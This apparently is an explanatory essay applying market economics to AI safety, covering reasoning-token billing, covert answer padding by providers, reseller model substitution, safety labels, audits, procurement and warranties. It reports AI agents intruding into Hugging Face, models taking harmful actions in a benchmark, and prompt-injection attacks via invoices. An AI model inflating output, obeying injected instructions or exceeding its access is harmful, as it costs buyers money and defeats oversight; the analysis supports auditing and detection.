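Antler and Spiegler built their model with literal hidden charges in mind, and AI has these too. Many models now reason at length before they answer, and customers pay for the reasoning tokens even when they can't see them. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text in runs that used it. At that share, a 1,000-token answer comes with nearly 18,000 tokens of reasoning. At GPT-5.5's rate of $30 per million tokens, the customer pays 3 cents for the answer and about 54 cents for the reasoning.

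Models differ so much in how long they reason that one with a lower token rate can cost more to use. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total, in one case 28 times as much. In a revised version with 12 kinds of task, the share rose to 32%. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that even repeated calls with the same question can vary a lot in cost. Buyers can see these charges on the bill, but it won't show them a safety failure such as a leaked file.

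A dishonest provider could go further and lengthen the answers on purpose. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed five ways to do this, including a hidden instruction to explain more and a secretly retrained model. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Here the hidden harm φ is the extra money on the bill. The provider must pay for the computing that produces the padding, so it gains less than the customer loses.

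The same researchers found a way to detect padding from outside by asking each question twice, once normally and once with a request for a longer answer. An honest service's answers become much longer the second time, whereas padded answers grow less because there is little room to add more. In tests on models the researchers controlled, the method detected padding 85% of the time on average and rarely flagged an honest set-up. It also flagged seven of the 15 commercial services they tested that resell access to OpenAI's models.

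The researchers say this doesn't prove cheating, because they couldn't see how the services worked. The seven flagged services included none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini, so newer models might simply react differently to the request for a longer answer. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the test flagged only four of the five services selling GPT-5.4 mini.

Bills can also vary when nobody cheats. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues found in *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025) that models sometimes split the same text into tokens in different ways. One German sentence came to 26 tokens for one user and 28 for another, and differences reached 15%. Buyers can't infer anything about the seller from this variation.

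Substituted models are a more serious problem for safety. Earlier audits cited in the padding research found that some resellers silently replaced the advertised model with another, and that bills were off by as much as 62.8%. A buyer who chose a model for its good safety results could be paying for that model but using one that nobody had tested for the purpose.

### Cheap Chinese models, read in two ways

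In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese AI models. It is close to a real case of buyers and observers seeing the same low price but disagreeing about what the price doesn't show.

Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). They download the models' weights and pay only to run them. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. Someone who tracked only that risk would conclude that these models were cheap and fairly safe.

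The chairmen explain the low price differently. In the report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China argue that Chinese developers can afford heavy losses because of state investment and subsidized computing, and that these developers copied some of their models' abilities from American models. The committees expect the real cost to come later, once companies depend on the models. The Select Committee expressed this concern in the title of its press release, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Some evidence supports this view. New licenses already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models could take six months, though it said it could switch away from most of the others more easily.

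Du's figures support a more innocent explanation. Training GPT-4.5 cost about 63 times as much as training DeepSeek-V3. Du attributes the gap to DeepSeek's more efficient design, since Chinese and American developers paid similar amounts for each unit of computing. But the data are too limited to rule out a subsidy, and DeepSeek could easily have had both an efficient design and state support. A buyer who knew about only one of them would be in the same position as the broker or the accountant.

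Neither side in this dispute is neutral. The chairmen want American alternatives to these models. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese industry experts who call the investigation political and warn that it would raise American companies' costs. The companies haven't published their own explanation of why the models are cheap, so it is hard to know how far they disagree with the chairmen.

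The chairmen also worry that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. Price doesn't reveal those differences, or even the ones that ordinary tests do detect. Alibaba lets anyone download both Qwen3-14B and Qwen3.5-27B for free, but in Lumen-bench, Qwen3-14B took harmful actions in 46% of trials and Qwen3.5-27B in 0.25%.

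## Safety labels and outside audits

Two free Qwen models have the same price, so a buyer who wants the safer one has to look at test results. A safety label is a public statement of a product's measured safety, issued by the seller or an outside body. A well-known argument implies that sellers of safe products should always publish their results, in which case buyers would hardly need to ask for labels.

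### Why silence should be bad news

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Suppose the hidden harm from AI agents is spread evenly across their makers, from $0 to $10 per task, and each maker knows its own figure and can prove it for free. If nobody published anything, buyers would expect $5 of harm from every agent. A maker whose agent does only $2 of harm could charge $3 more by publishing, and every other maker below $5 would also gain. Once they have all published, the silent makers average $7.50, so those between $5 and $7.50 want to publish too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst maker is silent.

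Proof usually costs money, though. In Boyan Jovanovic's 1982 model, which Daughety and Reinganum compare with their own, sellers have to pay to disclose. If every maker with more than x dollars of harm per task stays silent, buyers expect (x + 10)/2 dollars of harm from a silent maker. A maker with x dollars of harm therefore gains (10 − x)/2 dollars per task by publishing, before the cost of publishing. If publishing costs $1 per task, only makers with less than $8 of harm do it. If it costs $3, the limit falls to $4 and 60% of makers stay silent, and if it costs $5, nobody publishes.

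An outside audit costs less per task the more tasks a developer sells. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, very roughly estimate that a basic outside audit of a frontier system costs $300,000 to $600,000. At $300,000, a developer that sells ten million tasks pays 3 cents per task, and one that sells 100,000 pays $3. The lack of a published audit is therefore a much worse sign for a large developer's system than for a small one's.

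A maker may also publish nothing because it has never tested its agent. Suppose publishing is free again, but half of the makers don't know how much harm their agents do, and buyers can't tell which half. Makers that know their figure then publish it only if it is below about $5.86, which is also the harm buyers expect from an agent with no published figure. If a maker knows its agent does $10 of harm, it can publish nothing, and buyers can't distinguish it from the makers that don't know. This is probably the most serious problem for AI, because developers can learn so little from their own tests.

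A law that forces sellers to publish what they know could discourage testing. In a 2006 model by Polinsky and Shavell, which Daughety and Reinganum discuss, companies do more research into their products' risks when they can keep bad results to themselves, so voluntary disclosure sometimes works better than a mandate. The law could avoid this problem by requiring the tests too, but then someone would have to decide what counts as an adequate test.

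Finally, unraveling happens only if buyers are suspicious of makers who stay silent. If buyers assume a silent maker is average and expect $5 of harm, every maker whose harm is above $5 stays silent, and buyers underestimate the harm from silent makers by an average of $2.50. People seem too trusting. In a laboratory experiment that Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin published in 2021, people who received no report made guesses that were too favorable. Erlei and colleagues note that when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthy food used them, but makers of unhealthy food often didn't.

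AI developers usually publish long reports that include some test results and leave out others. A buyer has to know which tests exist to notice that one is missing. The freight broker might read 100 pages about a model without noticing that none of them covers attacks through invoices.

### Why a certifier might reveal very little

An outside certifier could solve some of these problems, but it has its own interests. Alessandro Lizzeri showed in 1999 that a certifier without competitors may earn the most by revealing almost nothing.

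Suppose agents are worth between $0 and $10 to buyers, spread evenly, and cost nothing to supply. A certifier that publishes each agent's exact value earns the most by charging $2.50. Makers of agents worth more than $5 pay for certification, buyers pay $2.50 for each of the other agents, and the certifier collects an average of $1.25 per maker. If the certifier instead gives the same seal to everyone who pays, and buyers assume that any agent without a seal is worth nothing, an agent without a seal sells for nothing and one with a seal sells for the average value, $5. Every maker will then pay almost $5 for the seal, so the certifier earns about four times as much, but buyers learn nothing about any agent's value.

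If some agents are worth less than nothing, the certifier rejects them, and the seal shows only that an agent passed a minimum standard. In Lizzeri's model, competition can lead certifiers to disclose much more. This may not happen in practice, because makers may choose the most lenient certifier. The model shows that widespread demand for a certificate is poor evidence that it is informative, though it doesn't imply that every pass-or-fail certificate is worthless.

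### Restaurant grades

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose, customers began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. For years, the grades were a standard example of a label that worked.

Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the hospital data in 2019, using better records that covered more years. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began, so illness was going to fall anyway. They found the same apparent effect in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading, and concluded that the result on illness didn't hold up.

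The improvement in inspection scores is weaker evidence, because inspectors may become more generous when a grade affects a restaurant's income. In an earlier study, Ho found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego had an A. Erlei and colleagues give a more favorable summary of the research on hygiene grades, saying it shows better practices and a shift in demand toward cleaner restaurants. Grades could have both effects without reducing illness much. Evaluating an AI label would likewise require records of actual losses as well as scores, especially because developers can train a model to do well on a known test.

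### A label for one danger out of two

In the three-state freight market, makers can sell shipping data in state (1,0), take commissions in state (0,1), and do neither in state (0,0). Buyers who watch for only one danger end up buying when the other is present. Antler and Spiegler don't study labels, but their equation for hidden harm can be used to work out a label's effect.

Suppose a public body announces whether makers can currently sell data, and every buyer sees and believes the announcement. Commission watchers then know both facts, so they become rational buyers. Buyers who tracked neither fact become data watchers. The label changes the outcome only in state (1,0):

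| State (1,0), with 1,000 makers | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $4.80 | $2.40 |
| Average harm per sale | $8.40 | $9.60 |
| Buyers' average loss per sale | $1.20 | $0 |
| Tasks sold | 765 | 588 |
| Total harm to buyers | $6,424 | $5,647 |
| Makers' total profit | $3,976 | $2,353 |

The label stops buyers from losing money by overpaying, and total harm falls. But the lower price also drives out the least harmful makers, so the average sale does more harm than before, and the label would seem to have failed if judged by harm per sale. Society loses about $706 from the missing sales, though fewer sales could be an improvement if harm cost buyers much more than makers gained from it.

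In state (0,1), nothing changes, because data watchers had already inferred from the price that their shipping data was safe. They still lose an average of $1 per task.

A label for one danger can increase the losses from another. Suppose the market contains only rational buyers and buyers who track neither fact. Without a label, the second group loses about 68 cents per task in state (0,1). With the label, the second group learns that data is safe, becomes more optimistic and loses $1 per task. These buyers still gain overall, because they stop losing 98 cents per task in state (1,0). But it would be reasonable to warn companies that an agent's clean privacy label may make them less careful about everything else.

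This label describes the market, so it doesn't certify any particular agent. Suppose instead that free and accurate audits showed how much each maker takes from its customers. A maker that takes nothing could then charge $12, and one that takes $5 could charge $7. Both would earn $4 per task, so scrupulous makers that now stay out of the market would enter. If an audit costs $300,000, a maker earning $4 per task needs at least 75,000 tasks to cover it.

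### How people used labels in an experiment

Erlei and colleagues tested labels on 330 people, who judged loan applications, hotel reviews and photographs of possible skin cancer. In each of 30 rounds, participants either made the decision themselves or handed it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

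Some participants saw no information about the systems, and others saw a label showing each system's accuracy in tests. The label showed high accuracy for all the good systems, but also for a third of the bad ones, which failed in actual use because their training data was poor. These numbers determine the expected accuracy of each strategy.

| Bad systems in ten | Right if chosen at random | Right if chosen by the label | Extra earnings with the label, per ten rounds |
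|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 36 coins |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 24 coins |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 8 coins (not statistically significant) |

A correct answer paid 30 coins, so the largest gain was worth slightly more than one extra correct answer in ten. People earned more with the label because they chose better systems when they used AI. The label didn't noticeably change how much they used it.

When the market had nine bad systems, even a system with a good label was right only about a third of the time. The researchers expected people to get about 55% right on their own, so participants should have ignored the AI. They still let the AI make about a third of their decisions. An imperfect label helps people choose among products, but these participants needed to realize that the whole market was bad.

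Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one with full information, including training data quality, so they could always identify the good one. They earned 91 coins more per ten rounds than people without labels. But they used AI for only 58% of decisions, and so earned nearly a fifth less than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI may explain why they didn't use it more.

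The experiment kept the price the same for good and bad systems, whatever the label showed. It therefore couldn't detect the main effects in the freight market, where a label lowers the price and some makers leave. Participants also learned after every round whether the answer was right. Buyers of AI agents rarely get such quick feedback about safety, so they may be slower to notice when a label is misleading.

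### What the labels and audits of 2026 cover

Several organizations now grade, certify or test AI, but they examine very different things.

| Scheme | What it examines | Who pays | What the examiners can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index | Developers' safety practices and plans | The institute, a nonprofit | Public documents and developers' answers to a survey |
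| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organization manages its AI | The organization | Internal procedures and records |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AI agents and the controls around them | The company seeking the certificate | Evidence of controls, plus technical tests |
| Basic audit proposed by Brundage and colleagues | One frontier system | Not settled | Several versions of the model and limited internal information |
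| US government tests | National-security risks of frontier models | The government | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could show the broker that a company has a process for handling AI risks, but not how often its agent obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice. AIUC-1 comes closer to measuring this because it covers agents. The American accountants' association AICPA recently began offering it together with a standard examination of a company's data controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says the combination includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and so has an interest in recommending them, but quarterly tests suit a changing product better than a certificate based on paperwork.

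The most detailed proposal for auditing frontier developers comes from AVERI, a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. The Decoder reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, based on how much an auditor has to take on trust.

At level 1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely believe what the company tells them. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but not a deliberate attempt to hide something. At level 2, they spend months interviewing staff and repeating some of the company's own tests, so they can catch a company that publishes only its favorable results. A level 2 audit would cost about $1 million or more. Level 3 requires years of access to everything relevant, and level 4 is supposed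 to detect even determined deception, as arms treaty inspectors would need to. Neither is feasible yet. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, did one of the first level 1 audits when it reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk.

Even a perfect audit of a model might not cover the broker's agent, because the company that builds the agent adds its own instructions, tools and filters, any of which can make the model easier or harder to attack. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the part it examined and still mislead people about the whole. They also want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the system changes, because changes can make those conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

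The US government has better access to AI models than most outside testers. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI agreed in May with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Developers may supply versions with weakened safeguards, which show what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that a presidential order in June encouraged developers to give the government 30 days of access before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts.

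These tests can protect the public even if they don't help buyers choose a system. CAISI published its evaluations of DeepSeek, but much national-security testing will probably stay secret. In August, the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would publish its framework for voluntary reviews, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

State laws may produce more public information. Illinois now requires frontier developers to have annual independent audits and sets rules for publishing the results, as Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains. California is setting standards for AI auditors and will ban unregistered ones, while Virginia is studying how to license auditors. The Illinois law focuses on catastrophic risks, so a developer could pass its audit and still sell a model that loses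 customers' payments.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

An auditor has a reason to report favorably if it expects to lose the client otherwise. On September 29, 2026, large AI companies agreed with the White House to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai points out that the agreement doesn't define who qualifies or what independence means. A company could have its safeguards assessed by the firm that designed them, or exclude its biggest risks from the audit.

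Frontier AI is especially prone to this problem because there are so few developers. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. They recommend limits on staff moving between auditors and developers, disclosure of financial ties, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. Their group includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and the company behind AIUC-1, who would gain from more demand for audits, though stricter independence rules would also restrict them.

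Even an auditor that takes no money from a developer needs the developer to cooperate and its employees to be willing to talk. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said that "talking to METR" was part of the job.

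OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. METR published its report in late August, before the dismissals, so they can't have influenced it.

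They could still affect later audits. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow may now tell an auditor less, even if OpenAI had good grounds for its decision. An auditor can reduce this risk by agreeing with the company beforehand, in writing, which employees may speak to it and about what. Higher-level audits would need such agreements most, because they depend on interviews and internal records that outsiders could not otherwise obtain.

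There is good evidence from another industry that changing how auditors are hired makes them more honest. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment with nearly 500 plants, reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly selected a group of plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants polluted less.

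The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI, with a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. This would be harder than in Gujarat, where an inspector could repeat a measurement at a chimney with standard equipment. Two competent teams can get different results from the same model, so a different result on a second test doesn't show that anybody was dishonest.

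### Typical scores and worst cases

A safety label has room for only a few numbers, so its designers must choose between showing how a system usually behaves and showing how badly it can behave. The difference can be very large, as it was between the results for the best and worst settings in Anthropic's injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

For ordinary mistakes, such as misreading an invoice, the average is more useful than a single terrible result. The broker will process thousands of invoices, and the average cost of mistakes is part of φ.

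Attackers don't choose their methods at random, however. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack. Agent A fails against each of them 1% of the time. Agent B fails against one kind 5% of the time and never against the other nine. Agent B's average failure rate is 0.5%, half that of Agent A. But once attackers discover its weakness, they will use only the attack that works, and Agent B will then fail five times as often as Agent A. A label that reported averages would lead the broker to the wrong agent.

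A worst-case score depends on how hard the testers try. If each test has a 1% chance of exposing a serious flaw, 50 tests have about a 39% chance of exposing it, and 500 tests have a more than 99% chance. A thorough auditor would make the same agent look worse, so makers would have a reason to hire a less thorough one. A usable worst-case score has to specify the testing effort, for instance by reporting how often attackers of a stated skill succeed within 200 attempts.

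Averaging across different subjects causes a similar problem. In both 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, the highest overall grade was a C+, but no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. A reader who saw only the overall grades would miss this. In the freight market, a label that reported only the average harm across all three states would be useless, because every buyer already estimates that average correctly.

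The best label for the broker would probably report the average cost of mistakes on ordinary invoices and the success rate of injection attacks after a fixed amount of effort. Both numbers would have to come from tests of the agent as the broker will use it, including in the languages the broker's suppliers write in, since a model like Llama-3.1-8B can be far less safe in Hindi than in English.

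## Procurement: bids, contract terms and insurance

The freight broker can only accept or refuse a published price, but a government department or a large company can invite competing bids, demand tests before it signs, and write into the contract who pays when something goes wrong. Many of these buyers then choose the lowest bid, which is risky if sellers can make money at the buyer's expense.

### How the lowest bid can come from the worst seller

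Antler and Spiegler don't study bidding, but we can use their condition for entering the market to calculate the lowest price at which a seller would take a contract. A seller of type π spends c on a task and gains πS at the customer's expense, where S is the most anyone can gain, so it breaks even at a bid of c − πS. Suppose c is $8 and S is $5. A scrupulous seller with π = 0.2 gains $1 and can bid as low as $7, while a ruthless seller with π = 0.9 gains $4.50 and can bid as low as $3.50.

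If the two undercut each other in an open auction, the scrupulous seller drops out at $7 and the ruthless one wins at just under that price. If the contract makes the winner repay 80% of the harm it does, the ruthless seller keeps only 90 cents of its $4.50, so it can't bid below $7.10.

| | No compensation | Seller returns 80% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scrupulous seller's lowest bid | $7.00 | $7.80 |
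| Ruthless seller's lowest bid | $3.50 | $7.10 |
| Winner | Ruthless seller | Ruthless seller |
| Winning price (just under) | $7.00 | $7.80 |
| Harm the buyer is left with | $4.50 | $0.90 |
| Buyer's total cost | $11.50 | $8.70 |

The clause raises the price by 80 cents and lowers the buyer's total cost by $2.80. Managers who look only at prices would blame their purchasing department for the increase. Even with the clause, the ruthless seller still wins, because as long as sellers keep any of what they take, whoever takes the most can bid the lowest. If sellers had to return all of it, both would bid $8.

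Partial compensation works better when the buyer loses more than the seller gains, as can happen with prompt injection. If every $1 the seller gains costs the buyer $1.50, returning 80% of the buyer's loss costs the seller $1.20 for each dollar gained, so being ruthless loses money. The scrupulous seller can then bid as low as $8.20 and the ruthless one only as low as $8.90, so the scrupulous seller wins. In this example, it wins whenever the contract returns more than two-thirds of the loss.

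Unlike a price that every seller charges, a bid can also reveal something about an individual seller. If a task costs $8 to run, a seller that bids $3.50 and expects to break even must be planning to gain at least $4.50 some other way. A ruthless seller would bid that low only if another ruthless seller was competing for the contract, since it could beat scrupulous rivals with a higher bid. The buyer's total cost would then be $8, because competition would have forced the winner to give up its hidden gain in advance by lowering its bid. When harm only transfers money, the buyer loses most if one ruthless seller competes against scrupulous ones and bids almost the same as they do.

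### When compensation doesn't work

A buyer can claim compensation only for harm it notices. If it notices half of the harm, a clause that returns 80% of the loss it notices returns only 40% of the total loss. In the example where each $1 a seller gains costs the buyer $1.50, the ruthless seller could bid as low as $6.20 and the scrupulous seller as low as $7.60, so the ruthless seller would win again.

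Delayed payment also weakens deterrence. At an interest rate of 5%, a seller that expects to pay a claim in ten years needs to set aside only 61 cents today for each dollar of the claim. The 80% clause then deters the seller about as much as a 49% clause with immediate payment, which is too little for the scrupulous seller to win the bid.

The seller may also be unable to pay. Suppose a contract carries a 1% chance of a $10 million loss and makes the seller fully liable. A company with plenty of assets has to add $100,000 to its bid to cover this risk. A startup with $2 million in assets can lose only $2 million, so it needs to add only $20,000 and can underbid the larger company by $80,000 even if its agent is no safer. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. A buyer can reduce it by asking bidders for proof of enough insurance or for a bank guarantee.

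### What the law does about suspiciously low bids

Article 69 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) requires public buyers in the European Union to ask for an explanation when a bid appears abnormally low. The bidder might point to an efficient process, a technical solution or unusually favorable conditions. The buyer can reject the bid only if the evidence doesn't satisfactorily explain the price. It must reject the bid if the price is abnormally low because the bidder breaks certain environmental, social or labor rules.

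This resembles the disagreement between the broker and the accountant over whether agents became cheaper because of efficient chips or skipped safety work. Article 69 helps by making the seller produce evidence, but a seller that bought better chips and also cut its safety testing could document only the chips. The article doesn't mention product safety, so the buyer would have to think to ask about the tests. It also doesn't define "abnormally low", and public buyers have often found it difficult to apply.

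A low price can also come from state aid. The buyer can reject a bid for that reason if the bidder can't prove in time that the aid was lawful. A startup can explain its low price by saying that private investors are covering its losses, and that may well be a satisfactory explanation even though it has nothing to do with safety.

Britain's Procurement Act 2023 lets a public buyer disregard an abnormally low bid after giving the supplier a chance to show that it can perform the contract at that price. The ruthless seller could probably show this quite easily, since its hidden gains make $3.50 enough.

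European public buyers can currently award contracts on price alone without explaining why, according to *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance on a leaked draft of new rules. Under the proposal the European Commission published in September 2026, quality would normally count for at least 30% of a bid's score, according to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*. A buyer could still decide on price alone if its specifications or contract conditions ensured sufficient quality.

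A 30% weight for quality might not stop the ruthless seller from winning. Suppose the lowest bid gets 70 points for price, other bids get proportionally fewer, and the scrupulous seller gets all 30 points for quality while the ruthless one gets none. If the scrupulous seller bids $7, the ruthless seller can still win by bidding just under $4. The buyer's total cost would then be about $8.50 instead of $11.50, so the rule would help a lot even though the same seller won. But this assumes the quality score measures safety. The proposal lets buyers choose their own quality criteria, and a buyer that gave the points for speed or customer support would lose this benefit.

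The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the new rules, which would apply only two years after entering into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*. Clifford Chance expected them to apply in 2029 at the earliest. Until then, Article 69 and the rest of the 2014 Directive remain in force.

US federal agencies have two main ways to choose among competing proposals. In a best-value tradeoff, an agency can pay more for a better proposal if it can justify the extra cost. In a "lowest price technically acceptable" competition, it sets minimum requirements and picks the cheapest proposal that meets them. The second method gives sellers no reason to offer a system that is safer than the minimum. Congress told the Pentagon in 2016 and civilian agencies in 2018 to avoid this method where practicable for information technology and cybersecurity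 services, which means that many AI purchases should use a tradeoff.

American rules are less strict about very low bids than Article 69. A company may knowingly offer a fixed price below its costs, and an agency generally can't penalize a fixed-price bid for being unrealistically low unless it announced beforehand that it would check for this.

### Public rules for buying AI

Two memoranda from the White House budget office set out how federal agencies should buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers data ownership, dependence on one supplier, and performance monitoring. Contracts for high-impact uses, such as decisions about people's rights or safety, must support the government's minimum risk practices, which include testing before use. M-26-04, from December 2025, is mainly about political neutrality and factual accuracy in language models. Under it, agencies should obtain documents such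 as a model's acceptable-use policy and a summary of its training, risks and limitations. These documents can contain safety results, but the memorandum doesn't require any particular score on a safety test.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, published the first draft of its own AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in the spring. The agency replaced the draft after two rounds of comments, and the final clause took effect on October 19. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers chatbots, agents and other products in which a language model is an important feature and handles government data. It overrides conflicting terms of service and requires sellers to report material violations within 72 hours.

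Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government reserves the right to test these models automatically for safety, bias and truthfulness, and to suspend their use at any time. A seller must also tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails. Buyers can't rely on the price to reveal such a change. If an agent became cheaper because its maker had removed a costly filter, a federal buyer should hear about it within a week, while the freight broker might never find out.

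The notice is limited because the seller initially decides whether a change is material, and because a model can become less safe without anyone weakening its guardrails, for example when attackers discover a new method. The clause also gives the government a right to test, but doesn't make good results a condition of the sale. An agency that never tests may know no more about safety than an ordinary customer.

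The clause does little to shift losses onto sellers. Will reports that if the government ends a contract because of the seller's failings, the seller owes at most 25% of the affected order's value for decommissioning the system. This cap doesn't apply to harm in general, but it shows how unwilling sellers are to accept open-ended costs, even when the customer is very large.

In March 2025, a Commission-supported group of procurement specialists updated the model AI contract clauses that European public buyers can use. The version for high-risk systems calls for risk management, technical documentation, and evidence of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These clauses come closer to demanding safety evidence than the GSA clause, but buyers choose whether to use them. British guidance is also mostly advisory. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to use AI securely and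 keep meaningful human control, but sets no safety score that suppliers must reach.

A public buyer can usually insist on safety evidence, but general purchasing rules rarely require it to. The clearest requirement is in the United States, where the agency using an AI system is responsible for testing it before high-impact uses. A small agency may lack the staff and computing budget to do this well.

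### A buyer and a seller who disagree about risk

GSA's first draft came after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

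*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the court cases over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and a parallel designation under a different law. In August, a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported in October that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

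Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what makes a supplier risky. Anthropic saw restrictions on weapons and surveillance as a way to prevent harm, most of which would fall on people other than the buyer. The Pentagon worried about depending on a supplier that might interfere with its use of a system it had paid for. In freight-market terms, the same restriction could reduce the harm to outsiders and increase φ, the harm the buyer expects to bear.

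Better information wouldn't necessarily resolve this kind of disagreement. Even if testers measured exactly how often Claude refuses military requests, the two sides might still disagree about whether a high refusal rate was good. A discount wouldn't resolve it either, because the Pentagon wanted freedom from restrictions and Anthropic wanted to keep them. The courts decided whether the designations were lawful, not who judged the risk correctly.

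Under GSA's final clause, a reduction in guardrails is something the buyer needs to know about, which differs from the Pentagon's view of Anthropic's restrictions. The two positions can be consistent, because a buyer may want a model that resists attackers and also want the final say over what the model does for its owner. But a seller that considers only one of these positions could easily misjudge what the government considers safe.

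### Warranties and indemnities

A seller can also volunteer to pay for harm its product causes. This promise can show that the product is good, because a guarantee costs the seller less when the product rarely fails. Michael Spence's *Consumer Misperceptions, Product Failure and Producer Liability* (1977) and Sanford Grossman's 1981 paper on disclosure both study how this works.

Suppose a safe agent fails on 1% of jobs and an unsafe one on 10%, and each failure costs the buyer $100. A warranty that covers the whole loss costs the safe seller $1 per job on average and the unsafe seller $10. As with full liability, a buyer with this warranty can compare prices without knowing which agent is safe.

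A partial warranty is much weaker evidence of safety than a full one. Suppose buyers believe that any seller who covers 80% of the loss is safe. An unsafe seller that offers this warranty pays out $8 per job on average. But buyers expect to bear only 20 cents of harm per job instead of $10, so the seller can charge $9.80 more and gains $1.80 by imitating the safe seller. In this example, only full coverage removes that profit, which fits Grossman's result that sellers of good products offer full warranties.

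Full warranties create moral hazard, which Grossman's basic argument leaves out. A broker who will get all stolen money back has little reason to check an AI agent's payments or restrict its access to the bank account. The problem is especially serious for agents because the customer decides what the agent can do. Sellers therefore have a good reason to leave customers with part of the loss, even if this makes the warranty less informative.

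Buyers who disagree about how often agents fail will also value the same warranty differently. A buyer who thinks agents fail on only 0.5% of jobs will pay no more than 50 cents for full coverage, although it costs even the safe seller $1 to provide. Buyers who underestimate the risk most need a warranty but are the least willing to pay for one. Spence showed that when consumers underestimate how often products fail, the market provides too little coverage and products that fail too often.

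AI companies have offered indemnities, or promises to cover a customer's legal losses, mostly for copyright claims. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend certain business customers if someone sued them over content the companies' models had produced. These promises usually come with conditions, such as leaving the model's filters on.

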